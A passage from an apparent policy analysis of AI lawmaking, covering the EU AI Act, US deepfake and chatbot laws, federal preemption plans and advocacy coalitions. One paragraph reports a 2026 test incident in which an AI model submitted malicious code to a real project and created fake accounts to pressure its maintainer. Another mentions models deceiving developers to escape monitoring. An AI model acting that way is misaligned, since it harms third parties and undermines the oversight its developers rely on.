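In March 2023 he and his co-negotiator, Brando Benifei, proposed classing systems like ChatGPT as high-risk. Members of Parliament reported 67 meetings with lobbyists on AI that month, the most in any month that year, according to *Byte by byte* (2023), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying. Parliament then dropped the high-risk label and wrote separate duties for foundation models, which it adopted by 499 votes to 28, according to Mondaq. The European Parliament's *AI Act*, a press release on the committee version, lists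 fundamental rights, health, safety, the environment, democracy and the rule of law as things the makers had to protect. Apart from safety, little on that list comes from the catastrophic-risk framing.

By December the central category was systemic risk, and negotiators were using computing power to identify it. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* traces this test to a research centre on AI governance and to a July 2023 paper on models with dangerous capabilities. The test entered the talks late, and the thresholds under discussion differed by a factor of 100,000. Researchers worried about catastrophe thus had a usable proposal when negotiators needed a way to separate the largest models from the rest.

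It is less clear how far fear of catastrophe drove the change. Gabriele Mazzini, the Commission's main drafter, blamed "enormous time pressure" and "apocalyptic scenarios" for a section that legislators added to a nearly finished law. Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*, which argues for cutting back the act, quotes these remarks from a Swiss newspaper interview. His account fits the systemic-risk category, which no earlier Council draft contained. But France had proposed duties for general-purpose systems 19 months before the deal. *Post-GPT Policy* (Kajava, Öhman and colleagues, 2025) studied how EU policy documents and media articles discussed risk around the time of ChatGPT and the act. The themes that stood out were cybersecurity, unequal access to computing power between regions, AI literacy and the effects of risks at scale. These themes fit a broad idea of systemic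 risk better than a focus on extinction.

The main opposition came from inside the Council. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct, with no sanctions at first, as Euractiv (2023) reported. Companies would have published information sheets on their models, including results of bias studies, according to Agence Europe. The governments wanted to protect their own start-ups, and France had particular hopes for Mistral, a company founded that year. Cédric O, a former French digital minister and an adviser to Mistral, had helped organise an open letter from 150 European companies against the rules.

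Negotiators settled the question within the first 22 hours of the final talks. The deal only partly followed Parliament's approach, though Agence Europe judged that this approach seemed to have prevailed. The duties are binding, as Parliament wanted, but its June text would have required every foundation-model provider to reduce risks, while the deal required this only of providers of the most capable models, which probably didn't include Mistral at the time. The deal also exempted free and open-source models from the basic transparency rules, according to an EU document that Fortune (2023) described. Business interests explain this narrowing quite well, but they don't explain why any binding duties survived when the three largest economies in the EU wanted none.

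ChatGPT's launch drew Congress's attention too. Members packed briefings that a few aides used to attend, and more than 50 had dinner with OpenAI's chief executive, yet a year after the launch the Deccan Herald found no resulting legislation. The two legislatures differ in many ways, but Kingdon would look at whether each already had a bill. The EU's was 19 months old when ChatGPT appeared, while American legislators had to start from nothing.

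### Laws that began with a named victim

In October 2023, boys at schools in Aledo, Texas, and Westfield, New Jersey, used AI to make fake nude pictures of girls they knew. Two of the girls, Elliston Berry and Francesca Mani, both 14, campaigned publicly with their mothers. Berry's pictures stayed on Snapchat for months, until Senator Ted Cruz's office intervened.

Cruz and Senator Amy Klobuchar introduced the TAKE IT DOWN Act in June 2024. The act makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people, real or AI-generated, without their consent, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The bill fitted Berry's experience almost exactly because it covered both the people who spread such images and the companies that leave them up.

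The Senate passed the bill without opposition in December 2024, but the House did not vote on it before that Congress ended. The sponsors reintroduced it in January. Melania Trump took up the cause, the House approved the bill by 409 votes to 2 in April, and the president signed it on 19 May 2025. Neither the victims nor the central proposal had changed since December, so the new political circumstances are probably why it passed. Large platforms supported it. Civil-liberties groups warned that companies would delete lawful material as a precaution, but they persuaded very few members to vote no.

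State legislators had an even easier job because they could extend existing offences. Virginia had added faked images to its law on private sexual pictures in 2019. After Mani's campaign, New Jersey's governor signed a deepfake law in April 2025, one of the 67 that MultiState counted that year. With so many earlier laws to copy, a legislator who read about a case in a local school could have a bill ready within weeks.

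Legislation on companion chatbots followed a similar course. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversation with a Character.AI chatbot. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company in October. Senator Steve Padilla of California introduced SB 243 the following January, and Garcia campaigned for it. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died that April, sued OpenAI. Their complaint quoted his conversations with ChatGPT at length. California's legislature passed SB 243 about two weeks later, and Governor Newsom signed it on 13 October.

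Under SB 243, a company must make clear that its companion is software if a reasonable person might be misled. It must have a procedure for responding to suicidal messages, and it must remind users it knows to be minors to take a break every three hours. Anyone injured by a violation can sue, which California's frontier act does not allow.

The Raine lawsuit more plausibly affected later legislation than this law. The bill passed soon after the suit was filed, but it was already near the end of its passage, and Utah and New York had enacted chatbot laws that spring. *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session* (Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) lists five states with chatbot laws from 2025, while Brennen's count of two covers only companion chatbots. Early in 2026, legislators in 30 states were considering more than 60 chatbot bills, many with special protections for children.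 A Tennessee bill would have made companies criminally liable for deploying AI that encourages a person to commit suicide. The laws that passed can be costly to break, because several allow damages at amounts fixed by statute, and Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026) warns companies of possible class actions. Congress was slower, and its main bill on the subject left a Senate committee only on 30 April.

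On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. Newsom objected that this might effectively ban minors from using the products. Technology trade groups had campaigned hard against the bill. Both bills responded to the same deaths and went through the same legislature and governor, so the deaths can't explain why only one became law. The bills' costs to companies and their definitions of the harm are better explanations. SB 243 treated the harm as a product's failure to warn and respond, while AB 1064 came close to treating the product itself as the harm.

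Advocates of frontier rules tried to use the same window. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan describe bills in Illinois, Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah that combined duties on catastrophic risk with child-protection requirements, such as a published plan for keeping children safe. In Kingdon's terms, the advocates were trying to attach an existing proposal to a more popular problem. This doesn't seem to have worked. By July, according to Brennen, Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah had no full frontier law, and Illinois enacted a different bill.

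### The surge of autumn 2026

On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Public attention to AI risk surged, according to *AISN #81*, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter for that month.

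An incident during a test in July added to the alarm. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person who maintained it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, analyzed the incident in October in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. The institute reported that no harm resulted.

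As of 5 December 2026, no statute appears to have followed the surge. The frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois all came before September. California's legislature ended its session on 31 August, so even a bill that Newsom signed in September had passed before the surge. Most other state legislatures don't meet again until January. The responses so far have been proposals from company leaders, a lawsuit and talks between governments.

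Three months is too short to call this a failure. The EU took a year after ChatGPT's launch to reach its deal, even though it was already negotiating a bill. The TAKE IT DOWN Act came 19 months after the incidents in Aledo and Westfield, and SB 243 came a year after Garcia's lawsuit.

But by Birkland's standards these were weak events. Coxon's resignation was sudden, but it gave the public only an expert's opinion, and Schiff found that American officials had made almost no use of such warnings before 2021. The test incident revealed the possibility of greater harm, but it happened with internet access on and safeguards against cyberattacks off, so a sceptic can blame the test conditions. The nearest thing to a victim was the maintainer of one software project. After a death from a chatbot, a legislator can appear with the victim's family at the bill signing, but no one can fill that role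 for extinction.

The proposals did not fit the problem very well either. State legislators had a tested model in SB 53, but that law makes developers publish and follow their own safety plans. The employees were asking for a way to slow development across borders, which no state can provide. No detailed plan for federal legislation came until November, when the head of Anthropic proposed one.

The policy researcher Anton Leicht foresaw some of this after the previous surge. In *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (2024), he argued that safety advocates had used the attention that followed ChatGPT's release too early, before the dangers were tangible. He reasoned that rules on future technology impose burdens at once and bring benefits later, if at all. He also warned that officials become less willing to believe dire predictions when earlier ones don't come true, and he expected opponents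 to be better organised the next time. California still enacted SB 53 less than a year after he wrote, but with much lighter duties than the bill Newsom had vetoed in 2024. By Leicht's reasoning, the 2026 test incident is a better basis for legislation than anything advocates had in 2023, because it involved a real model and a real software project.

### Events that led to no law

A well-known weakness of Kingdon's theory is that researchers usually identify a policy window after a law has passed through it, when the explanation cannot fail. The criteria in Cvetkovska's bachelor's thesis, which applied the theory to the Commission's 2021 proposal, illustrate this. The thesis counts the problem stream as ready if any one indicator, event or piece of feedback has drawn policymakers' attention, which for AI is nearly always true. It counts the politics stream as ready once the Commission commits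 itself to the subject, and by then a proposal is likely anyway.

A fairer test includes events that seemed likely to lead to legislation but didn't. In January 2020, Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams in front of his family, a case that Schiff and Schiff later described in their emails to state legislators. The case became public that June, weeks after the murder of George Floyd had made policing a central issue in American politics. Within days, members of Congress introduced a bill to halt federal use of facial recognition. All three streams seemed to have met, but the bill never got a vote.

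A famous victim doesn't guarantee a law either. In January 2024, fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread to millions of people on X. Within a week, senators introduced the DEFIANCE Act, which would have let victims sue the people responsible. The Senate passed it that July, but it lapsed because the House did not vote on it.

| Event | Visible victim | Ready proposal | Opposition | Result |
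|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williams's arrest, 2020 | Yes | Federal bill within days | Police groups | No vote in Congress |
| ChatGPT, 2022, in the EU | No | Council draft from May 2022 | Three governments and industry | Binding duties, narrowed |
| ChatGPT, 2022, in Congress | No | No agreed bill | Industry, mostly against strict rules | No law on such models |
| School deepfakes, 2023 | Yes | State laws from 2019, federal bill in 2024 | Civil-liberties groups | TAKE IT DOWN Act, 2025 |
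| Swift deepfakes, 2024 | Yes | Federal bill within a week | Little in the Senate | Lapsed in the House |
| Teenagers' suicides, 2024–25 | Yes | Two California bills | Industry, especially against the stricter bill | One signed, one vetoed |
| Resignation, letter and test incident, 2026 | Hardly | Only in part | Federal administration | No statute by 5 December |

Visible victims alone are a poor predictor of legislation. Williams and Swift were as visible as anyone in the table, while the EU regulated general-purpose models without a victim. A ready proposal is a better predictor. Every law in the table had a draft or a model behind it before the window closed, but so did three of the failures, which suggests that a draft is necessary but far from sufficient. Opposition distinguishes the two chatbot bills and helps explain the Williams case. It does not explain why the DEFIANCE Act lapsed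 after passing the Senate, since lack of time in the House is at least as likely a cause.

Seven hand-picked cases can't settle the matter, and a different selection might make victims look more important. The table also leaves out harms that produce no event. Gradual job losses don't happen on a single day that reporters can write about. Most biased decisions don't produce a news event either, because rejected applicants seldom learn that a program treated them differently. Colorado passed its 2024 discrimination act without a case that was widely known in the state, and the act's defenders had no well-known victim to point to when the legislature replaced it two years later.

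The 2027 state sessions will test, against predictions made in advance, whether the autumn of 2026 opened a window for laws on catastrophic risk. If it did, frontier bills should do clearly better than they did in 2026, even in states where no large developer supports them. Illinois was the only state to enact a full new frontier law in 2026. If legislators again pass a dozen laws on chatbots and one on frontier models, the surge changed what people were talking about without making legislators more willing to enact frontier laws.

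## How the choice of venue changes which harms are regulated

State legislators can pass frontier or chatbot laws in 2027 only if Congress leaves them the power. Since 2025, federal politicians have produced several plans to take some of that power away through *preemption*, the displacement of state law by federal law on the same subject. The plans differ over which harms the states would still regulate, which the federal government would regulate instead, and which no specific rule would cover.

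### How an issue changes hands

A *venue* is an institution with authority to decide an issue, such as a legislature, agency or court. In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones argued that an issue's venue and its public image tend to change together. One of their main cases was nuclear power, which most Americans in the 1950s heard about as cheap, clean energy. A single federal agency and a friendly congressional committee controlled the policy. When critics began to stress accidents and waste, other committees, courts and state utility regulators had a reason to claim authority over part of it. Their hearings and lawsuits produced more bad news, which drew in more institutions. Utilities had almost stopped ordering new reactors before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979.

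Advocates can try to start this process themselves by *venue shopping*, or moving an issue to the institution most likely to decide it their way. In a 2003 article, Sarah Pralle described forest campaigners in British Columbia who had made little progress with the provincial government, so they took their case to foreign buyers of Canadian timber. She found that such choices were often less calculated than "shopping" suggests. Groups experimented, preferred venues that suited their skills and beliefs, and sometimes moved because their understanding of the problem had changed.

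Pralle also wrote about pesticides. In 1991 the small town of Hudson, Quebec, banned their use on lawns. Canada's Supreme Court upheld the ban ten years later, and many other towns copied it. The national government was responsible for regulating farm chemicals, but a town council could deal with a health risk in people's gardens.

### Why the states went first

American states have broad authority over health, safety and consumer protection, and in most of them one party controls both the legislature and the governorship. A bill in the US Senate usually needs 60 of 100 votes. Members of Congress have introduced many AI bills, but few have come close to enactment, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026).

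The three state frontier laws are nearly identical and partly stand in for the missing federal law, an arrangement OpenAI called "reverse federalism." When Governor Hochul signed New York's law, she presented it as building on California's to create a common benchmark while the federal government lagged behind. California's law lets officials accept compliance with an equivalent federal incident-reporting rule, if one is ever adopted.

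Legislators who borrow from existing laws tend to copy text that has already got past a governor and industry opposition. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills with foreign rules, finds that the most demanding state proposals failed, while modest ones close to existing company practice became law. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, notes in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that the main House draft took some of its transparency provisions almost word for word from California's SB 53. A definition that California's legislature settled on in 2025 thus became the starting point for federal law.

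### From a moratorium to a federal framework

In 2025, Republicans made the first serious attempt at preemption by adding a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to a budget bill, offering almost nothing in return. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, it would have stopped states from enforcing laws that "limit," "restrict," or "regulate" AI models, systems or automated decision systems, but allowed laws that helped the industry. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), a group that campaigns for AI rules, warned that it would affect both frontier bills and much wider regulation of algorithms. It would have blocked both Colorado's discrimination act and New York's frontier bill. General laws on civil rights or fraud would have survived, and the House version also exempted provisions with criminal penalties, which include many deepfake laws.

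In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee had negotiated a five-year version with exemptions for child safety and for artists' voices and likenesses, then decided the exemptions were too weak and moved to strike the moratorium entirely. Opposition was weaker than the margin suggests, because even Ted Cruz, the moratorium's chief Senate sponsor, voted to remove it once the deal had collapsed. Still, the dispute that ended the deal was about present harms and had little to do with catastrophic risk.

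President Trump returned to the subject in November, declaring that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard", as the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) reports. A president can't cancel state laws by himself, so his December 2025 executive order pressured states instead. It created an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department to sue states and told the Commerce Department to look into withholding broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. It also required agencies to consider whether they could make competitive grants depend on a state's AI laws, according to EducationCounsel's *E-Update for December 22, 2025* (2025).

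The order treated some harms as more legitimate subjects for state law than others. It exempted child safety and data centres from the preemption it sought, but singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination on the ground that the ban might force models to give false answers. On this reasoning, the ban itself harms anyone who wants truthful answers from a model.

It is hard to tell which states the threats deterred. According to Brennen, 61 percent of states under full Republican control and 69 percent of those under full Democratic control had passed an AI law in 2026 by July. States without a new law stood to receive an average of $921 million in broadband money, compared with $742 million for states with one. That difference is consistent with deterrence, but it would reverse if California alone passed a law, as Brennen expected.

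In March 2026 the White House published a framework for AI legislation. Morgan Lewis' *White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center* (2026) lists its six themes: children, energy, intellectual property, censorship of lawful speech, education and jobs, and light federal oversight without a new AI regulator. Catastrophic risk was not among them. Under the framework, Congress would override state AI laws that were unduly burdensome or conflicted with federal policy, but states would keep some general laws and control over their own purchase and use of AI.

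Blackburn released her own preemption draft, the Trump America AI Act, which would have kept some state consumer-protection powers. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* reported that House Democrats introduced the GUARDRAILS Act on the same day to protect state authority. Neither side had enough votes to pass its proposal.

### The congressional plans of 2026

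In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model more capable of cyberattacks than any earlier system. Bullock describes a marked change in Washington afterwards. Officials who had spent months dismissing security concerns about AI set up voluntary government testing of new models before release. On 12 June the administration went further, using export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to a related model, Fable 5. In practice, this forced Anthropic to withdraw the model from the public.

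This sequence fits Baumgartner and Jones's account of venue change. Once the administration saw frontier models as possible cyberweapons, the issue moved to national security officials, who had powers that no state legislature has. The administration became no friendlier to state frontier laws, however, because it hadn't changed its mind about who should deal with the danger.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June. Obernolte had backed the 2025 moratorium and had spent months looking for a Democratic partner. According to Bullock, Trahan wrote that Mythos persuaded her to join him. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office says the draft would require large frontier developers to publish safety plans, report incidents and hire federally licensed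 auditors. In exchange, it would bar states for three years from enforcing any law specifically aimed at the development of AI models.

The federal definition of catastrophic risk keeps the states' casualty and damage thresholds, but the Future of Privacy Forum points out that it drops the requirement of a "single incident". This change could cover some of the slow or scattered harms that the state laws exclude. The draft also covers certain safety incidents in which nobody is hurt but, unlike the state laws, leaves out incidents in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring.

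*Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Trahan's office, divides the affected state laws into two groups. It says the draft would "federalize" the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws and "preempt" others, including a California act that requires developers to summarise their training data. The draft would also preempt part of a California act on watermarks for AI-generated images, sound and video, and replace it with voluntary standards. The draft's text does not distinguish between the two groups, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports. Both groups of state laws would stop operating, but binding federal rules would replace only the frontier laws.

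The draft also addressed job losses caused by AI, which most AI laws ignore. Employers planning mass layoffs already have to give 60 days' notice. The draft would also have required them to say whether AI was a substantial factor and to estimate its share of the job losses, but not to prevent any of the layoffs.

In late July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which narrowed preemption to the catastrophic risks that the federal rules address. States would keep authority over child safety, privacy, consumer protection and their own purchasing, according to *ICYMI*, from Trahan's office. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft, supported the revised bill. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill still displaced state safeguards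 and gave whistleblowers no way to report violations.

In September, Reuters reported that Cruz, the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the majority leader, John Thune, were negotiating a bill that would override state AI laws. Its federal requirements were stronger than any the states had enacted. Stan (2026) writes in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that, under the reported terms, developers would have a duty to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and the government could block the release of an unsafe model, subject to a challenge in court. Semafor reported that Cruz described the subject as catastrophic risks "involving biological or nuclear threats". This is narrower than the state definition, which also covers cyberattacks and loss of control. The negotiators had published no text, so the scope of the override was unknown.

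*Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) states that Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic was reportedly a large part of the motive for the bill. If so, the resignation influenced a federal negotiation even though it produced no state law. Cruz had earlier cancelled a committee session on AI before the August recess to concentrate on child safety, a small example of one AI harm displacing another on a committee's calendar.

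On 19 November, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy released an outline of the SAFE AI Act, another House bill. The bill would require safety frameworks and incident reports from frontier developers and give the government emergency powers to stop a dangerous model. Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling", meaning states could adopt stricter rules. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) quotes Maloy praising the room the bill leaves for her state, Utah.

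The table shows what each plan would do about the main harms. The last column means that no AI-specific rule would apply. General laws on discrimination or fraud would remain in force throughout.

| Plan | Left to the states | Moved to Washington | Left without a specific rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Some crimes, such as deepfake offences | Nothing | Biased decisions, chatbots, catastrophe |
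| Executive order, December 2025 | Child safety, data centres | Nothing until Congress acts | Biased decisions and catastrophe, if the pressure works |
| White House framework, March 2026 | States' own use of AI | Children, energy and copyright, in part | Catastrophe, and bias where state rules count as burdensome |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Deepfakes, most chatbot rules, biased use of AI | Catastrophe, notice of AI layoffs | Training-data summaries, some watermarks, perhaps bias testing by developers |
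| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Child safety, privacy, consumer protection | Catastrophe | Catastrophe for a time, if state laws lapse before federal rules are ready |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | Unknown | Biological and nuclear catastrophe | Unknown |
| SAFE AI Act outline, November 2026 | All current subjects, including stricter frontier rules | A minimum standard for frontier models | Nothing new |

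The first three plans included no federal rule on catastrophic risk, which is the central subject of the last four. None of the plans adds a federal rule on biased decisions, and at best they leave the legal treatment of those decisions unchanged.

### Where development ends and use begins

Under the June draft, a state law's survival depended on whether it regulated the *development* of a model or its use. The draft defined development as what a developer does before deployment, including setting training goals, training and fine-tuning the model, and deciding whether it is safe or capable enough to release. Laws on "post-deployment activities" would survive. DLA Piper's *US Federal* concludes that laws on companion chatbots would be unaffected, while the three frontier laws could be overridden.

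The Future of Privacy Forum points out that many state laws don't divide neatly between use and development. A requirement to tell users that a chatbot is software concerns use, while a rule that changes how the company trains the chatbot before release might concern development, even if both exist to prevent suicide. In 2026, California legislators were considering a bill that would require risk assessments before a companion chatbot's release, which could count as either. The table applies the June draft to five simplified state rules.

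| State rule | Development or use? | Binding federal replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Employers may not use a hiring tool that discriminates | Use | Not needed |
| Developers must test a hiring model for bias before selling it | Arguably development | None |
| A chatbot must tell users that it is software | Use | Not needed |
| Developers must train chatbots not to encourage self-harm | Doubtful | None |
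| Frontier developers must publish a safety plan | Development | Yes |

The gap in the second and fourth rows exists because the draft would have preempted laws on the development of *any* AI model but put its main new duties only on frontier developers. A small company's hiring model falls far below the computing threshold. A state could therefore lose the power to make that company test for bias without any federal agency gaining it.

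The line between use and development also favours some explanations of harm over others. A legislator who blames the employer for a biased rejection can write a rule on use and keep it, but one who blames the company that trained the model has to write a rule on development and may lose it. Much of the research behind the present-harm framing, including *Gender Shades*, traced bias to how companies built and tested their systems, so the June draft would have protected rules based on the explanation those researchers found less convincing.

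It is uncertain how much the draft would have preempted. Bullock notes that no existing preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so judges would have no precedent to follow. The phrase is fairly narrow, but he doubts that a court would confine it to the three frontier laws. He argues that if the sponsors meant only those three, an amendment saying so would win over most of the AI safety groups that opposed the draft, along with other critics such as child-safety advocates. The FRONTIER Act largely did this by defining what it displaced according to the harm rather than the stage of production.

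### Agencies and courts

A regulator or judge can act on AI without an AI law, but only if the harm fits an existing one. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer-protection violations, CBS News reported. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported later that month that it was also demanding testimony from Anthropic executives.

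At the FTC, catastrophic risk becomes a question of honesty and consumer injury. A company that promises to test its models for dangerous abilities but doesn't may have deceived its customers. If it openly says that it does minimal testing, the deception case is much weaker, although the danger may be greater. The FTC could still try to prove that the practice was unfair, but it would have to show substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits don't outweigh. This test suits harms that have already happened. In 2023, the FTC used the same powers to bar the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years after its system wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters.

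The FTC's powers can serve more than one definition of harm. Trump's December 2025 order asked the agency to explain when its ban on deception overrides state laws that make AI systems alter truthful answers. Colorado's legislators considered unequal treatment the harm, but the order invited the FTC to treat correcting for it as harmful.

A committee chair can keep an issue out of a legislature by ignoring a bill indefinitely, but a judge has to rule on a complaint, if only to dismiss it. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want the court to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal. No bill before Congress with a realistic chance of passing would do that. The plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company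 leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

Claims about extinction risk are difficult to bring under California's main unfair-competition statute because, since 2004, private plaintiffs have had to show that the practice cost them money or property. Human extinction is a future harm, so it has not yet caused such a loss. The executives' warnings may help to prove that the companies knew of a risk, but not that the plaintiffs lost anything. The family of a dead teenager also faces problems in proving causation, but has suffered an injury that courts recognise.

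The June draft preserved laws of general application. If the plaintiffs did succeed, a court order halting frontier development under a general consumer statute might therefore have survived, even though a California rule requiring only a short summary of training data would not have.

### What the midterms change

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, as Klaassen, Klonick and Smith report in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026). All bills that have not passed by then, including the FRONTIER Act, will lapse and have to be reintroduced. A Democrat will replace Cruz as chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, which makes a broad override of state laws without a federal substitute very unlikely.

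New chairs may also bring present harms back onto the federal agenda. Before the vote, Biometric Update's *AI regulation set to become US midterm battleground* suggested that Democrats might seek a national baseline with algorithmic impact assessments and civil-rights testing, which would be the first federal rule specifically for biased AI decisions. The chairs can hold hearings and issue subpoenas without anyone else's agreement, but to pass a law they will still need Republican votes in the Senate and the president's signature. Trump's order treated Colorado's version of such a rule as an example of what was wrong with state regulation.

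Regulation of catastrophic risk has better prospects because all three current efforts, in the House and the Senate, are bipartisan. The election is more likely to change how much state authority those bills displace than whether they define AI risk as catastrophe. Klaassen and colleagues expect the patchwork of state laws to continue but see a chance of a federal standard.

### One national rule or many state ones

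The case for a national rule is strongest for catastrophic risk, because a cyberattack or pathogen can cross state lines and the evidence about a model's dangers may be classified. Bullock's main argument concerns regulatory capacity. Under the Illinois law, developers choose and pay their auditors, and state officials have no explicit power to write detailed standards for them. Auditors could end up competing to be the least demanding. The June draft would have let a federal agency license auditors and revoke their licences, and let the Commerce Department set a minimum quality for safety plans. In California, Bullock notes, xAI complies with the law by publishing a cursory plan, and officials have no realistic way to demand a better one.

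Bullock nevertheless judged the June draft harmful on balance because of its preemption clause. He also doubted that the Commerce Department would prioritize the work, since its secretary, Howard Lutnick, had shown little sympathy for AI safety concerns. A single national regulator does little good if its head doesn't want to regulate. Trahan's office responds that state attorneys general could enforce the federal rules too.

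Preemption could also leave a period with no working law on catastrophic risk, because it could take effect the day the bill is signed, while the federal system might take years to build. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warned that the draft depended on evaluation methods and certified assessors that do not yet exist. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which works on auditing, praised the FRONTIER Act but asked for state laws to stay in force until their replacements are ready, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *What They're Saying*. Congress could fix this fairly easily by ending state authority only when federal enforcement begins.

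Frontier laws are the most uniform part of state AI regulation, because New York and Illinois copied California's. Chatbot laws vary much more. Brennen reports, for example, that Republican-backed bills tend to have stronger age checks and more parental oversight. Supporters of preemption usually complain about a patchwork of 50 different regimes, and Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) cites avoiding one as a reason for the FRONTIER Act. That complaint applies best to chatbot laws, which the 2026 House bills would mostly leave alone. It has some force for future frontier laws, since a fourth state need not copy the first three.

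The case for state regulation is that states act when Congress doesn't, and that a bad state law does less damage than a bad national one. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the June draft would turn the current floor into a federal ceiling, Roll Call reported. A federal floor, as in the SAFE AI Act outline, would keep most of the advantages of national capacity while letting states go further. But developers would lose the certainty of a single rulebook, which is the main reason many of them want federal legislation.

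### Do actors choose a venue for the definition or the result?

Most of the American evidence suggests that people choose a venue because of the result they expect from it. Obernolte supported preemption in 2025 with no federal safety rules attached, and in 2026 with extensive ones. He wanted the federal government to decide both times, although his proposals defined risk very differently. The administration resisted state frontier laws both before and after it began to treat frontier models as a security threat.

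Advocates of regulation have been flexible in the other direction. Public Knowledge opposed federal preemption in June and backed a bill with a narrower version of it in the summer. In September it joined Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 18 other organisations in a letter asking the Senate for a strong federal floor that preserved states' right to go further. Public Citizen signed that letter and went to court in San Francisco two months later. Both groups seem willing to work at any level of government and try whichever venue is open, much as Pralle's forest campaigners did.

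The way a harm is defined still limits which venues can regulate it. Federal officials can claim exclusive authority over a cyberweapon more plausibly than over a chatbot that harms a child, and even Trump's order left child safety to the states. People who prefer a particular venue therefore have a reason to describe a harm in terms that suit it. Trahan seems to have done the reverse, changing her view of the danger before her position on the venue. She says Mythos changed her view, and she then accepted a preemption clause that she would have had strong political reasons to avoid.

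Comparing the FRONTIER Act with the SAFE AI Act outline separates the question of venue from the question of harm more cleanly than any of these histories does. Both concern severe risks from the most advanced models, and both rely on safety frameworks and incident reports. They differ most clearly over whether states may do more. Because the two bills largely agree on the harm, if sponsors revive both in the next Congress, a company or campaign group that supports one and opposes the other will show how much it cares about who decides.

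## How coalitions decide what a bill can contain

OpenAI opposed a catastrophic-risk bill in California in 2024 and endorsed one in Illinois in 2026. Shifts like this strongly influence what a bill contains, because a sponsor needs allies to testify and write letters, and each ally wants something added or removed. California's two frontier AI bills are an unusually good example of this bargaining. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both, and they addressed much the same harms, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first and signed the second.

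### Beliefs, allies and learning

The political scientist Paul Sabatier developed the *advocacy coalition framework* in the late 1980s to explain policy disputes that last a decade or more. In his account, legislators, officials, campaigners and researchers who share beliefs about an issue coordinate for years to change policy. He sorted their beliefs into three levels. *Deep core* beliefs are general values, such as how much future generations matter compared with people alive today, which people rarely give up. *Policy core* beliefs apply those values to one subject and cover how serious the problem is, what causes it, and whether government should step in. *Secondary* beliefs concern details such as thresholds, deadlines and fines.

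People choose allies who share their policy core beliefs and bargain over secondary ones. Learning, which Sabatier defined as a lasting change of mind due to experience or evidence, also mostly affects secondary beliefs. He thought opponents were most likely to learn from each other in a forum of experts with enough prestige that neither side could ignore it. Bigger changes usually need a shock, such as a disaster or a new government, or a stalemate so damaging that both sides let a broker negotiate. Sabatier and his colleagues also described a "devil shift", in which opponents see each other as more powerful and more malicious than they are.

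Most American alliances on frontier models formed in 2023 or later, so it is too early to know which are coalitions in Sabatier's sense and which are temporary.

### Who is on which side

Safety organisations want binding duties on the developers of the most capable models. Civil-rights and consumer groups care more about testing and appeal rights for decisions on jobs, loans and benefits. Child-safety groups are more concerned with chatbots and social media, and unions with job losses and surveillance at work. Start-up investors generally oppose rules on how companies develop models. Open-source developers, who publish models for anyone to modify, worry about being held liable for what others do with them.

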